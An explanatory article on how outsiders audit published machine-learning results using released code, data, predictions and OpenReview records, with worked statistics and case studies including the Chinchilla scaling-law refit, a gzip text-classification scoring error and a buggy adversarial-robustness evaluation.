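# Open code and public review records as tools for auditing published machine-learning claims

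## What is published with a machine-learning paper

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full-length papers and are often at least as prestigious as journals. Three of the largest are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A typical paper proposes a method, tests it and reports a score. Since the whole experiment runs on computers, the authors can in principle share all of it with anyone, and many release at least their code. Some conferences also publish the reviews they used to decide whether to accept a paper.

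An audit is a check of a published claim by someone other than its authors, using the material they released. Reviewers do only part of this checking before publication. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2019 survey of NeurIPS reviewers. In 5,298 answers, reviewers said that a submission came with code, but in only 2,255 did they say they had looked at it. How much more an outsider can check after publication depends on what the authors and the conference put online.

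### Code, data and other artifacts

An artifact is anything released with a paper besides its text. Suppose a paper presents a program that names the animal in a photograph. The program is right for 84% of the test photographs, compared with 80% for the baseline, the existing method used for comparison. The 84% result comes from two stages of computing, training and inference. In training, the program adjusts its weights, often millions of numbers, until it does well on photographs with known answers. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the program labels photographs that are new to it.

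Authors may release files from both stages, from one or from neither. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe a common compromise in which companies publish the weights and inference code but withhold the training code.

Training code lets an outsider repeat the experiment from the beginning, given the data and enough hardware. An outsider can also find problems just by reading the code. For instance, they might find that the program trained the model on the test photographs. This is a case of data leakage, in which test information reaches the model during training or selection and inflates its score. Other bad practices may leave no trace in the code. For example, researchers could train the model ten times, report only the best run, and release code that doesn't show the other nine.

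With the weights and the inference code, an outsider can check that the finished model labels 84% of the test photographs correctly, which takes far less computation than training the model again. But as Hicsonmez and colleagues point out, one can tell very little from the weights about how they were obtained, so a model trained on the test photographs would also pass this check.

Published data let an outsider look for photographs that appear in both the training set and the test set. The outsider can also check the ground truth, the answers that a benchmark (a standard test) treats as correct. Some authors cannot release their data, especially in medicine and finance. Pineau and colleagues suggest that these authors add results on a public dataset.

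Saved predictions are the model's answers, one for each test photograph. Evaluation code scores those answers and produces the reported number. Anyone who has both, plus the ground truth, can recompute the 84% without running the model. Hicsonmez and colleagues timed five experienced reviewers at this task. A short script took them about five minutes on average, and a longer one with a custom measure took between 45 minutes and an hour. Dishonest authors could forge the predictions, so the check is mainly useful for catching honest mistakes in computing or copying a figure.

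Logs are records that software keeps during an experiment, such as the error over the course of training. They are evidence that a reported result came from a real run, and they seldom raise privacy or licensing problems, so even authors who must withhold their code can usually share them. Logs cannot rule out data leakage, or a program that looks up the right answer from a photograph's file name.

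Many code releases are incomplete in ways that are easy to miss when glancing at the repository. The public code may cover only two of a paper's five datasets. It may also omit techniques that raised the paper's main score, such as ensembling, which combines the answers of several models.

The code may also exist in more than one version, so an auditor has to establish which one produced the reported number. NeurIPS accepts a file of up to 100 megabytes with each submission in 2026, keeps it confidential during reviewing, and asks for a link to a public copy if the paper is accepted. ICML publishes the code originally submitted but takes no supplement with the final paper, so a later version has to go in an outside repository. ICLR makes supplementary code public along with the paper, unless authors choose to show it only to the reviewers and their supervisors.

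### The review record

A review record consists of the published reviews, scores, author replies, decision and comments on a paper. All three conferences keep these records on OpenReview, a website that runs the reviewing process and displays as much of it as the organisers choose. ICLR shows the most, and its 2026 round is an example of the order in which the parts of a record are added.

For ICLR 2026, authors submitted anonymous papers by 24 September 2025, and ICLR published the anonymous reviews on 11 November. Each paper usually has three to five reviewers, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025). Each reviewer summarises the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and asks the authors questions. Reviewers also score the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, state how confident they are, and give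 an overall rating, which in 2026 was an even number from 0 to 10.

The authors then had until 3 December to post a rebuttal, their written reply to the reviewers. During that time they could also upload a revised paper, and ICLR ran a program that marked the changes. Anyone with an account could comment. The reviewers then conferred privately with the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing and summarise it in a meta-review. Decisions were scheduled for 22 January 2026. After decisions, ICLR adds the authors' names to every submission, including the rejected and withdrawn ones, and keeps the papers and reviews online.

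The public review record is incomplete. Participants can restrict a comment to reviewers or organisers. OpenReview also displays only the final version of each review, so a reviewer who raises a score after the rebuttal overwrites the old one. Kargaran and colleagues had to download the scores when the reviews came out and again after the rebuttals, and found that about a quarter of the scores for ICLR 2025 had changed in between. Earlier versions of the paper and its supplement stay public, so auditors can see which figures the authors changed during review.

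ICLR's 2026 review scores are probably a poorer guide than usual to what reviewers thought after reading the rebuttals. In the middle of the discussion, a user extracted the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs from OpenReview and released them for a large share of the submissions. ICLR (2026) received reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. ICLR gave area chairs until 6 January to write their meta-reviews and noted that scores had never been the only basis for a decision.

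### How much each conference publishes

Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, sort reviewing policies into three kinds. Under closed reviewing, only the authors and the people handling the paper see the reviews. Partially open reviewing publishes the reviews of accepted papers by default and lets authors decide whether to publish the reviews of rejected ones. Fully open reviewing publishes the reviews of every submission. All three keep the reviewers anonymous. Most of the 2,385 researchers who answered the team's survey wanted at least some openness.

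Peer review is fully open at ICLR and partially open at NeurIPS. ICML kept its reviews closed until 2025, when it first published reviews and replies for accepted papers. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML also committed to publishing the original submission alongside the final version so that readers can compare the two.

| Rules for 2026 | ICLR | NeurIPS | ICML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Fully open | Partially open | Partially open |
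| When reviews become public | During reviewing | After decisions | After decisions |
| Rejected papers and their reviews | Public | Public if the authors opt in within two weeks | Public if the authors opt in |
| Revised paper during the discussion | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The last row affects what an auditor can learn, because authors at NeurIPS may put new results into a rebuttal but cannot change the paper until after acceptance. A correction may therefore appear in the discussion and never reach the final text. The sources disagree on whether outside commenters at ICLR may stay anonymous. Rao and colleagues say they may, whereas ICLR's guide for 2026 requires them to give their names. ICLR kept that requirement and full openness in its rules for the 2027 conference, and scheduled the release of reviews for 29 October 2026.

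The publisher of *Nature* announced in *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard* (2025) that the journal would publish the reviewers' reports and the authors' responses with every accepted research paper submitted from 16 June 2025 onwards. Authors had been able to opt in since 2020.

Open reviewing in machine learning goes back to 2013, when the first ICLR published anonymous reviews, required commenters to use their real names and let authors revise their papers as often as they liked. OpenReview began the same year. Its founders at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Soergel, Saunders and McCallum, had argued in *Open Scholarship and Peer Review* for experimenting with different degrees of openness, and they built the site so that each conference could choose how open to be. NeurIPS moved to OpenReview in 2021, as McCallum, Bok and Beygelzimer recount in *OpenReview NeurIPS 2021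 Summary Report*.

Code sharing increased sharply a little later. In 2019 NeurIPS made authors fill in a reproducibility checklist, with questions about data, code, statistics and computing. It also said it expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm, and it invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, said they had no conclusive evidence that the papers were better. The checklist answers were also not fully reliable. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code at submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. NeurIPS still requires the checklist in 2026. None of the three conferences requires code, and the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025.

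### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means obtaining the reported result again from the authors' own code and data, while replication means obtaining it with newly written code or new data. A reproduction repeats any mistakes in the original code and data. If the evaluation code counts some wrong answers as right, for example, everyone who runs it will get the same inflated score. Someone who writes new code from the paper's description will probably not make the same mistake. But a failed replication is harder to interpret, because the cause may be a vague description or an error in the new code.

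Researchers use "reproduced" and "replicated" inconsistently, and the official definitions have changed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, awards badges to papers whose results another team has obtained. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the meanings of "Results Reproduced" and "Results Replicated" to match usage in other sciences. Older badges kept their wording, so "replicated" on a badge from 2019 means the same as "reproduced" on one from 2021. Pineau and colleagues use a third scheme, in which running new code on the same data tests whether a result is "robust", and replication requires different data.

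Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, reviewed 101 papers presented as work on repeatability, reproducibility or replicability. Of these, 16.8% dealt mainly with whether a different team could get the results from the original code and data. A larger group, 19.8%, was actually about how to choose the best of several models.

Some cases fit neither definition well. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) describes running original code on different hardware, which its authors place between the two. Studies that send questions to a company's language model are even harder to classify, because the company may have changed the model since. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) concludes that repeating such a study meets neither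 of ACM's definitions. Readers who see either term would do well to check whose code and data the team used.

### Three questions an audit may ask

To check whether the code reproduces a paper's reported number, an auditor runs the released files and compares the output with the paper. An exact match is often unrealistic because training involves random choices. A seed (the number that fixes those choices) makes a run repeatable on one machine, but small differences in arithmetic between machines can still change the result. The auditor therefore needs to know how much variation is normal. Authors can show this by reporting the spread over several runs, but for 36% of NeurIPS submissions in 2019, they answered that error bars did not apply to their results.

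Code can reproduce the reported 84% exactly and still differ from the method described in the paper. It may train on more data than the paper mentions, or leave difficult photographs out of the test. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that such differences are not uncommon, partly because page limits lead authors to omit details. Finding them requires a close reading of both the paper and the code.

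*Does the number support the conclusion?* Suppose the animal program passes on both counts, and its authors conclude that their new method is better than the old one. If they also trained it with a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the extra four points may have come from that. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Musgrave, Belongie and Lim that found this problem across research on metric learning, which trains programs to judge how similar two things are. Papers in that field had changed several components at once relative to the older baselines, so the gains from the proposed methods looked misleadingly large, even though the results could be perfectly reproducible.

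Rerunning the released code cannot settle a dispute over whether a paper compared its method fairly with a baseline. That requires a fairer comparison, such as one that gives the baseline the same optimiser. The review record is a good place to check whether a reviewer asked for one and how the authors replied.

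## How a reader recomputes a reported figure

A reader who doubts the animal program's 84% can check it at four levels. Each level takes more work than the one before, and most require more from the authors.

| Level | What the reader needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on the published table | The paper | Impossible percentages, wrong averages, inconsistent figures | Anything that went wrong before the numbers reached the table |
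| Recomputing the score from saved predictions | Predictions and ground truth | Faulty evaluation code, a miscopied score | Forged predictions, data leakage, wrong ground truth |
| Rerunning the evaluation on released weights | Weights, inference code, test data | Predictions the model does not really make, test photographs left out | Data leakage in training, a lucky run picked from many |
| Retraining | Training code, training data, hardware | A lucky run, training data missing from the release | Mistakes in the code that the reader reruns, an unfair baseline |

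### From arithmetic to retraining

Arithmetic checks take minutes and work on any paper. On a test set of 250 photographs, each photograph is worth 0.4 percentage points, so a single run can score 84.0% or 84.4% but not 84.2%. A score of 84.2% isn't necessarily an error, since it may be an average of several runs, but the authors should have mentioned the averaging. Claimed improvements are also worth recalculating. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% is a gain of four percentage points, a relative gain of 5%, and a one-fifth reduction in mistakes, and these figures are easy to confuse.

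To recompute the score from saved predictions, the reader compares each prediction with the ground truth and counts the matches. Writing the few lines of code for this from scratch is best, since rerunning the paper's evaluation code would repeat any mistakes in it.

Results for individual test items also let a reader change an assumption and see how much the figure changes. Outsiders have done this with the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long people take, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed it from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is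 therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

A second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined the human task times, which METR treats as exact. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If more skilled people set the times for the harder tasks, that bias could change the doubling time too, but only METR has the data needed to test this.

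Rerunning the evaluation on released weights produces new predictions, so the reader no longer has to trust the saved ones. The same weights and photographs should give almost exactly the same score, so even a small shortfall needs explaining. The researchers may have released only one model of an ensemble, or dropped difficult samples from the test, which Hicsonmez and colleagues say they have seen.

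Retraining is the only level of checking that repeats the whole experiment, and its failures are the hardest to interpret. A lower score may come from an unlucky seed, different hardware or an unreported setting. A matching score can also mislead, because retraining repeats any data leakage in the training code.

Running released code does not always amount to any of these checks. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that a script may recreate a table by reading results that the authors had already saved. The output then matches the paper exactly, but the reader learns only that the table agrees with a file. This comparison can expose a typing mistake but very little else. A script that finishes in seconds when the experiment should take days is one warning sign. The reader can also temporarily remove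 the results file and see whether the script still works. Dong and colleagues count a run as successful only if it generates fresh numbers or fresh data for a plot.

### A missing square root

Dong and colleagues illustrate a mismatch between reported and recomputed figures with a constructed example, simplified from the kind of problem they met when coding agents audited a conference's papers. In the example, a paper reports a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 0.80 for Model A and 0.60 for Model B. It says that one script reproduces both figures to within 0.001 from data included in the release. The agent runs the script without trouble and gets 0.64 for Model A and 0.36 for Model B.

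These gaps are 160 and 240 times the stated tolerance. A reader can see without opening the code that 0.64 is 0.80 squared and 0.36 is 0.60 squared. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. For example, two predictions that miss by 1.12 and 0.16 have squared errors of 1.2544 and 0.0256, which average 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.80. The script had skipped the square root and printed the mean squared error under an RMSE heading.

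In the example, a human reviewer approves the agent's query, and the author acknowledges the mistake and adds the square root. The agent runs the corrected script and gets 0.80 and 0.60, and the reviewer closes the matter on its recommendation. The mistake was in the code, and the paper's figures were correct. An auditor can't assume this in advance, because copying the wrong numbers into the paper would produce the same mismatch.

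If the paper had also reported 0.64 and 0.36 as RMSEs, the mistake would have been harder to find, because the faulty script would have reproduced the published figures. Only a reader who recomputed the metric with new code would have noticed. Model B would still have ranked ahead of Model A, because squaring keeps positive numbers in the same order, but its error would have appeared 44% lower when the true difference is 25%.

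### Telling an error from noise

A tolerance of 0.001 suits a calculation with no randomness. For most machine-learning results, the reader has to work out how large a difference chance could produce between the reported and recomputed figures, which depends on which steps the reader repeated.

An accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of photographs, and another set from the same source would have given a slightly different one. If p is the accuracy and n the number of test photographs, the typical size of this difference, known as the standard error, is

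√(p(1 − p)/n)

For an accuracy of 84%, p(1 − p) is 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.1344. The standard error is √(0.1344/100), or 3.7 percentage points, with 100 photographs and 0.37 points with 10,000. About 95% of such estimates fall within two standard errors of the accuracy the program would have on an unlimited supply of similar photographs. This gives a range of roughly 77% to 91% for the small test set and 83.3% to 84.7% for the large one. A four-point lead over the baseline could easily be luck on the small set but is very unlikely to be luck on the large one. The formula assumes that the photographs are independent, so it understates the uncertainty if many of them show the same animal.

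Comparing two programs on the same photographs takes more care, because both tend to fail on the hard ones. The standard error of the difference in accuracy depends on how often exactly one program is right. Suppose the new program gets 40 more photographs right than the baseline, out of 1,000. If it alone is right on 50 and the baseline alone on 10, the four-point lead has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the counts are 120 and 80, the standard error is about 1.4 points. The paper would report the same two accuracies in both cases, so a reader needs the saved predictions to compute the standard error.

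The standard error doesn't explain a gap between the reported and recomputed figures when a reader reruns the same weights on the same photographs, because no new sample is drawn. On 10,000 photographs, a gap of half a percentage point means that at least 50 answers have changed, which is more than small differences in arithmetic between machines would normally cause.

Retraining adds another kind of variation, since each seed produces a slightly different model. Suppose five seeds give 83.1%, 84.6%, 83.8%, 84.9% and 83.6%. The average is 84.0%, and the standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average, is 0.74 points. A reader who retrains once and gets 82.5% has no strong reason to suspect an error, especially since five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. A result of 80% would be more than five standard deviations below the average, and the seed alone would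 be unlikely to explain it.

To judge how a method would do with a new seed on new photographs, the reader needs to combine the variation from the seeds with the variation from the test set, roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. With 10,000 photographs the total is √(0.37² + 0.74²), or 0.83 points, and most of it comes from the seeds. With 100 photographs the total is barely more than the 3.7 points due to the test set, so running more seeds would hardly help.

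Publishing only the best of several seeds also creates a gap that a reader can detect. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.1 points here. Someone who retrains the model several times will therefore get scores that average about a point below the published one. A single run can't distinguish this gap from bad luck, and many papers give no spread to compare it with. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that researchers often accept moderate differences, and that the limit depends on the community, the task and the dataset.

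### Checking the Chinchilla scaling law without its data

Papers released without their data sometimes show much of it as points on a chart. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published in 2022 by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, examines how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (weights). They concluded that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, so a model with twice the parameters should train on twice the tokens. They then followed this rule to build Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

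The team had estimated this rule in three ways. The third fits a single formula to the results of the training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Given values for the five constants E, A, B, α and β, a reader can calculate the best N and D for any compute budget.

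In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI set out to repeat this third estimate without a table of the runs. They began with a scatter plot in the original paper, where each dot represented a model. A dot's horizontal position showed the compute used in training, its height showed the number of parameters, and its colour showed the loss. The team converted the PDF to SVG, a format that stores each dot's coordinates and colour as text, and used the axis labels and colour scale to convert these into values for compute, parameters and loss. The number of training tokens can be calculated from the compute and the number of parameters.

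The readings were slightly rough because the vertical axis had no tick marks and the colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the accuracy of the loss values to about 0.01. The team ended up with 245 points and excluded five outliers, which were models trained on very little text for their size. Including the outliers did not change the main conclusions.

They then followed the original fitting procedure. An optimiser starts from each of 4,500 combinations of values for the five constants and adjusts the values to fit the formula to the points as closely as it can. The procedure keeps the closest fit.

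| Constant | Published | Refitted | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The fivefold difference in B means little by itself because its standard error is so large. The differences in E and β are far too large to be due to chance. They also matter in practice because the published constants imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the original paper's other two methods and the 20 used to train Chinchilla. The refitted constants give around 20.

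The published confidence intervals were also inconsistent with each other. According to the formula, the best model size grows in proportion to C^a and the best number of tokens to C^b, where C is the computing budget and a and b add up to one. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a, which implies 0.545 to 0.546 for b, but they reported 0.542 to 0.543.

Besiroglu and colleagues objected to how narrow the ranges were. They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap: draw 240 points at random from the 240, allowing repeats, refit the curve, and do this thousands of times to see how much the answer moves. Their 80% interval for a was about 0.05 wide, some fifty times the published width. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the published precision would have required about 2,500 times as many, or 600,000 training runs. (Their paper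 prints this product as 240 × 2,116, which is really about 508,000. The argument survives, but an auditor's figures need checking too.)

After the first version of the critique appeared, Borgeaud, a lead author on the original paper, explained the cause on Twitter. The team had set the optimiser to minimise the average misfit per point instead of the total. The same constants minimise both, but an optimiser stops once its progress falls below some threshold, and averaging over 400 or so points makes every improvement about 400 times smaller, so the program stopped before it reached the best fit. In the bootstrap it hardly moved from its starting values, so the answers barely varied and the intervals came out far too narrow.

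Besiroglu and colleagues traced most of the poor fit to rounding. The paper prints β as 0.28, but its TeX source, the file that produces the PDF, has the value 0.2849 in a comment. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the rounded figure raises the last term of the formula by 13%, from about 0.30 to 0.34. On the team's measure of fit, restoring the missing digits closes roughly 87% of the gap between the published curve and the refitted one. The remaining gap is still statistically significant and comes from the early stopping.

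With the correction, all three methods now support the original paper's main conclusion that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. The correction also showed that the exact ratio is uncertain, since for budgets of 10^26 operations or more the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The fitting recipe is still widely used. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) again defines the misfit as an average and runs the optimiser largely on default settings, so anyone who borrows the recipe should check that the optimiser has really finished.

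### What METR derived from OpenAI's loss record

In the Chinchilla case, the auditors had a published curve to test against the points. METR's November 2026 calculation also began with points on a chart, but there was no curve to test, so METR drew one.

The points come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist. It gives one number for each of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, showing how well the model predicts text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Each number was measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Pachocki hoped that developers would adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

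The reported figure is the log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The reader gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in the sample, the reader takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. The chart shows about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model, according to *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026). A value of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%.

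Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the values for METR against the models' release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. They left an internal OpenAI model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The rounded slopes are consistent with any ratio from 6.9 to 7.3.

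Any reader can repeat this fit from the published points. Checking the points would require the sample of code and the models, and OpenAI released neither. Of the four levels, outsiders can reach only arithmetic on the table.

The ratio also depends on how well a straight line describes the years before 2026. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, as much as the slower line falls in three and a half years. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. So the slope of 0.022 averages an early drop and a long plateau, and the "seven times faster" figure would change if the record began with GPT-4.

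Mowshowitz is also concerned that the chart may not correct for a change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the text is cut. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and an average loss of 0.90. If a new tokeniser cuts the same text into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the average rises to 0.95. An uncorrected change could hide progress before 2026 and exaggerate the ratio. It would not explain a bend in February 2026, nearly two years after GPT-4o came out. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve may be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

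Even if the bend is real, the points don't show what caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that the bend fits what people already knew about OpenAI, which had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up. gw doesn't claim this is certain, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

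Another developer's record could help, because OpenAI's troubles would not have affected it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the loss curve of Anthropic, a competitor, which also falls over time. The two companies' loss levels are hard to compare because their tokenisers and test texts differ, but readers can still compare when each curve steepens. Knowing how much compute went into each OpenAI model would also help, since a company catching up on size should show a jump in compute at the same point. Raschka wanted to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

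## Errors found in released code

OpenAI released a chart of its loss figures without any supporting material, so readers could check little more than the arithmetic. Released code lets readers see how a number was produced. Sometimes the code measures something other than what the paper describes. In other cases the number is roughly correct but the authors' explanation of it doesn't hold up.

### Text classification with gzip

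Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *“Low-Resource” Text Classification* to sort texts by topic with gzip, an ordinary program for compressing files. A compressor saves space by replacing repeated strings with short references. Two texts on the same subject share many strings, so compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. The team turned this into a distance between two texts:

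distance = (J − S) / L

The distance between two texts is (J − S)/L, where J is the compressed length of the two joined together, and S and L are the smaller and larger of their separate compressed lengths. Suppose text x compresses to 100 bytes, text y to 110, and the two together to 150. Their distance is (150 − 100)/110, or 0.45. If a third text, z, compresses to 105 bytes alone and 190 together with x, its distance from x is (190 − 100)/105, or 0.86, so y is closer to x. The method needs no training or graphics chip. It gives a new text the most common label among the k closest training texts.

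The paper's boldest claim was that gzip scored higher than BERT and every other method in the comparison on each of five datasets unlike the text BERT had learned from. BERT is a well-known language model with 109 million parameters. The datasets contained news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi, Swahili and romanised Chinese, and short Filipino texts about dengue fever. Within days, more than 1,500 users had starred (bookmarked) the code on GitHub.

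*"Low-Resource" Text Classification: A Parameter-Free Classification Method with Compressors* (2023) uses gzip to find the k labelled texts most similar to a new one, then predicts the new text's label from theirs. It mostly sets k to 2. Ken Schutte, a reader, found an error in how the released code scored ties. When the two neighbours had different labels, the code counted the prediction as correct if either label was right. This is top-2 accuracy, which allows the method two guesses, whereas a classifier like BERT gets one.

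The correct label for the headline "Chipmaker cuts price of its fastest processor" is Business, but the closest training headline is labelled Technology and the second closest Business. A program that uses the closest headline's label predicts Technology and scores 0, while one that picks randomly between the two labels scores 0.5 on average. The released code gave a score of 1 because one of the two labels matched the correct one. This rule can't be used to classify a new headline because it requires knowing the correct label.

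Suppose that, of ten headlines, both neighbours have the right label for six and the wrong label for two, and the other two are ties that include the right label. Breaking the ties by coin toss gives 7 correct on average, or 70%. The released code counts both ties as correct, which gives 80%.

Opitz (2023) shows in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* that the coin-toss score is always halfway between the scores with all such ties counted as right and all counted as wrong. In the example, that is halfway between 80% and 60%. Schutte reran the method on AG News, a set of English news items, with the program *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*. It gave 93.7% under the original scoring, as published, and 86.3% with random tie-breaking. By Opitz's rule, counting every tie as wrong would give 78.9%. So about 15% of the test items were ties that included the right label, and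 the original scoring counted all of them as right.

Using two neighbours was an odd choice, as Schutte argues in *Low-Resource Text Classification* (2023), a blog post that borrows the paper's title. It usually gives the same answer as using one, because either the two labels agree or the tie is broken by trusting the closer neighbour. The table compares the published scores with Schutte's results for one neighbour.

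| Dataset | gzip, published | gzip, one neighbour | BERT, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Kirundi news | 90.5% | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| Swahili news | 92.7% | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| Chinese news (Sogou) | 97.5% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Filipino dengue texts | 99.8% | 99.9% | 97.9% |

With the code corrected, gzip trails BERT on four of the five datasets, although the original claim was that it won on all five. Two of the gaps are too small to matter, given a standard error for each accuracy of about 0.6 points on the 4,254 Kinyarwanda articles and 0.1 points on the 60,000 Chinese ones. Gzip clearly loses only on Swahili, since the Kirundi test set has just 923 articles and a two-point gap there could be luck.

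The exception in the last row comes from a separate mistake. Schutte used a program to check the datasets for repeated texts and found that every Filipino test text was also in the training set. Both sets had 4,015 texts, although the paper lists 500 for testing. Opitz suspects an error in loading the data. A method that looks for the most similar training text will then find a copy of the test text, which explains the near-perfect score. Opitz got 85.1% on this dataset with two neighbours and random tie-breaking, which by the halfway rule means both neighbours were right only about 70% of the time. Since the first neighbour is nearly always a copy, 70% is probably closer to what gzip would score on Filipino texts it hadn't seen.

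Data leakage affected the African news datasets too. In the Kirundi dataset, 631 of the 698 distinct test articles also appeared in the training set, and in the Kinyarwanda dataset, 643 of 2,702 did. Such leakage can raise the scores of every method in the table, so correcting the tie rule doesn't make the remaining scores trustworthy.

Jiang and colleagues had tested a simple word-counting classifier on their seven English datasets but left it out of the table for the other five. Opitz also trained one and got 88.9% on Kinyarwanda, 89.9% on Kirundi and 89.9% on Swahili, which beats both BERT and the corrected gzip on all three. Word counting also did best with only five training examples per topic, a setting in which the paper had said gzip excelled. Part of that claim still holds, because gzip with one neighbour beat BERT by 34.0% to 24.0% on Kinyarwanda and by 42.6% to 39.6% on Swahili.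 Word counting scored higher than both, with 46.1% on Kinyarwanda and 63.9% on Swahili.

The paper's lead author replied to Schutte on GitHub and defended the scoring. The released program had an option to break ties at random, but the published figures came from runs that did not use it.

Readers could have found the fault only in the repository. The paper prints a 14-line version of the method, which returns a single label and so doesn't contain it. A reader who ran that version would have got lower scores than the published ones, but couldn't have known whether the paper was wrong or they had made a mistake.

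### SABRE's robustness to altered images

An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. SABRE is a defence against such images, accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. The usual measure for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still labels correctly after a simulated attacker has altered them.

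Measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the simulated attack. Most simulated attacks use the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. If the code hides or distorts the gradient, the attack can't reliably find the changes that increase the error. The altered images then cause few mistakes, and the classifier gets a high score even though it is as easy to fool as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

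Nicholas Carlini found clear signs of gradient masking in the evaluation of SABRE, a defence against adversarial examples. Gradient masking can make a defence look stronger than it is by hiding the gradients that many attacks rely on. Carlini traced the problem to a bug in the evaluation code. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting one line in SABRE's original repository reduced robust accuracy to 0%, which means the simulated attacker could fool the classifier on every image that the classifier had labelled correctly.

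A careful reader could have suspected a problem with the paper without seeing the code. In a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) writes that the paper made mathematically impossible claims and that its own figures contained evidence of a faulty evaluation. Accuracy under attack has hard mathematical limits. For example, an attacker who may change every pixel by half the full brightness range can turn any image the same uniform grey. No classifier can tell identical grey images apart, so with ten equally common categories, an accuracy above 10% under this attack must be an error.

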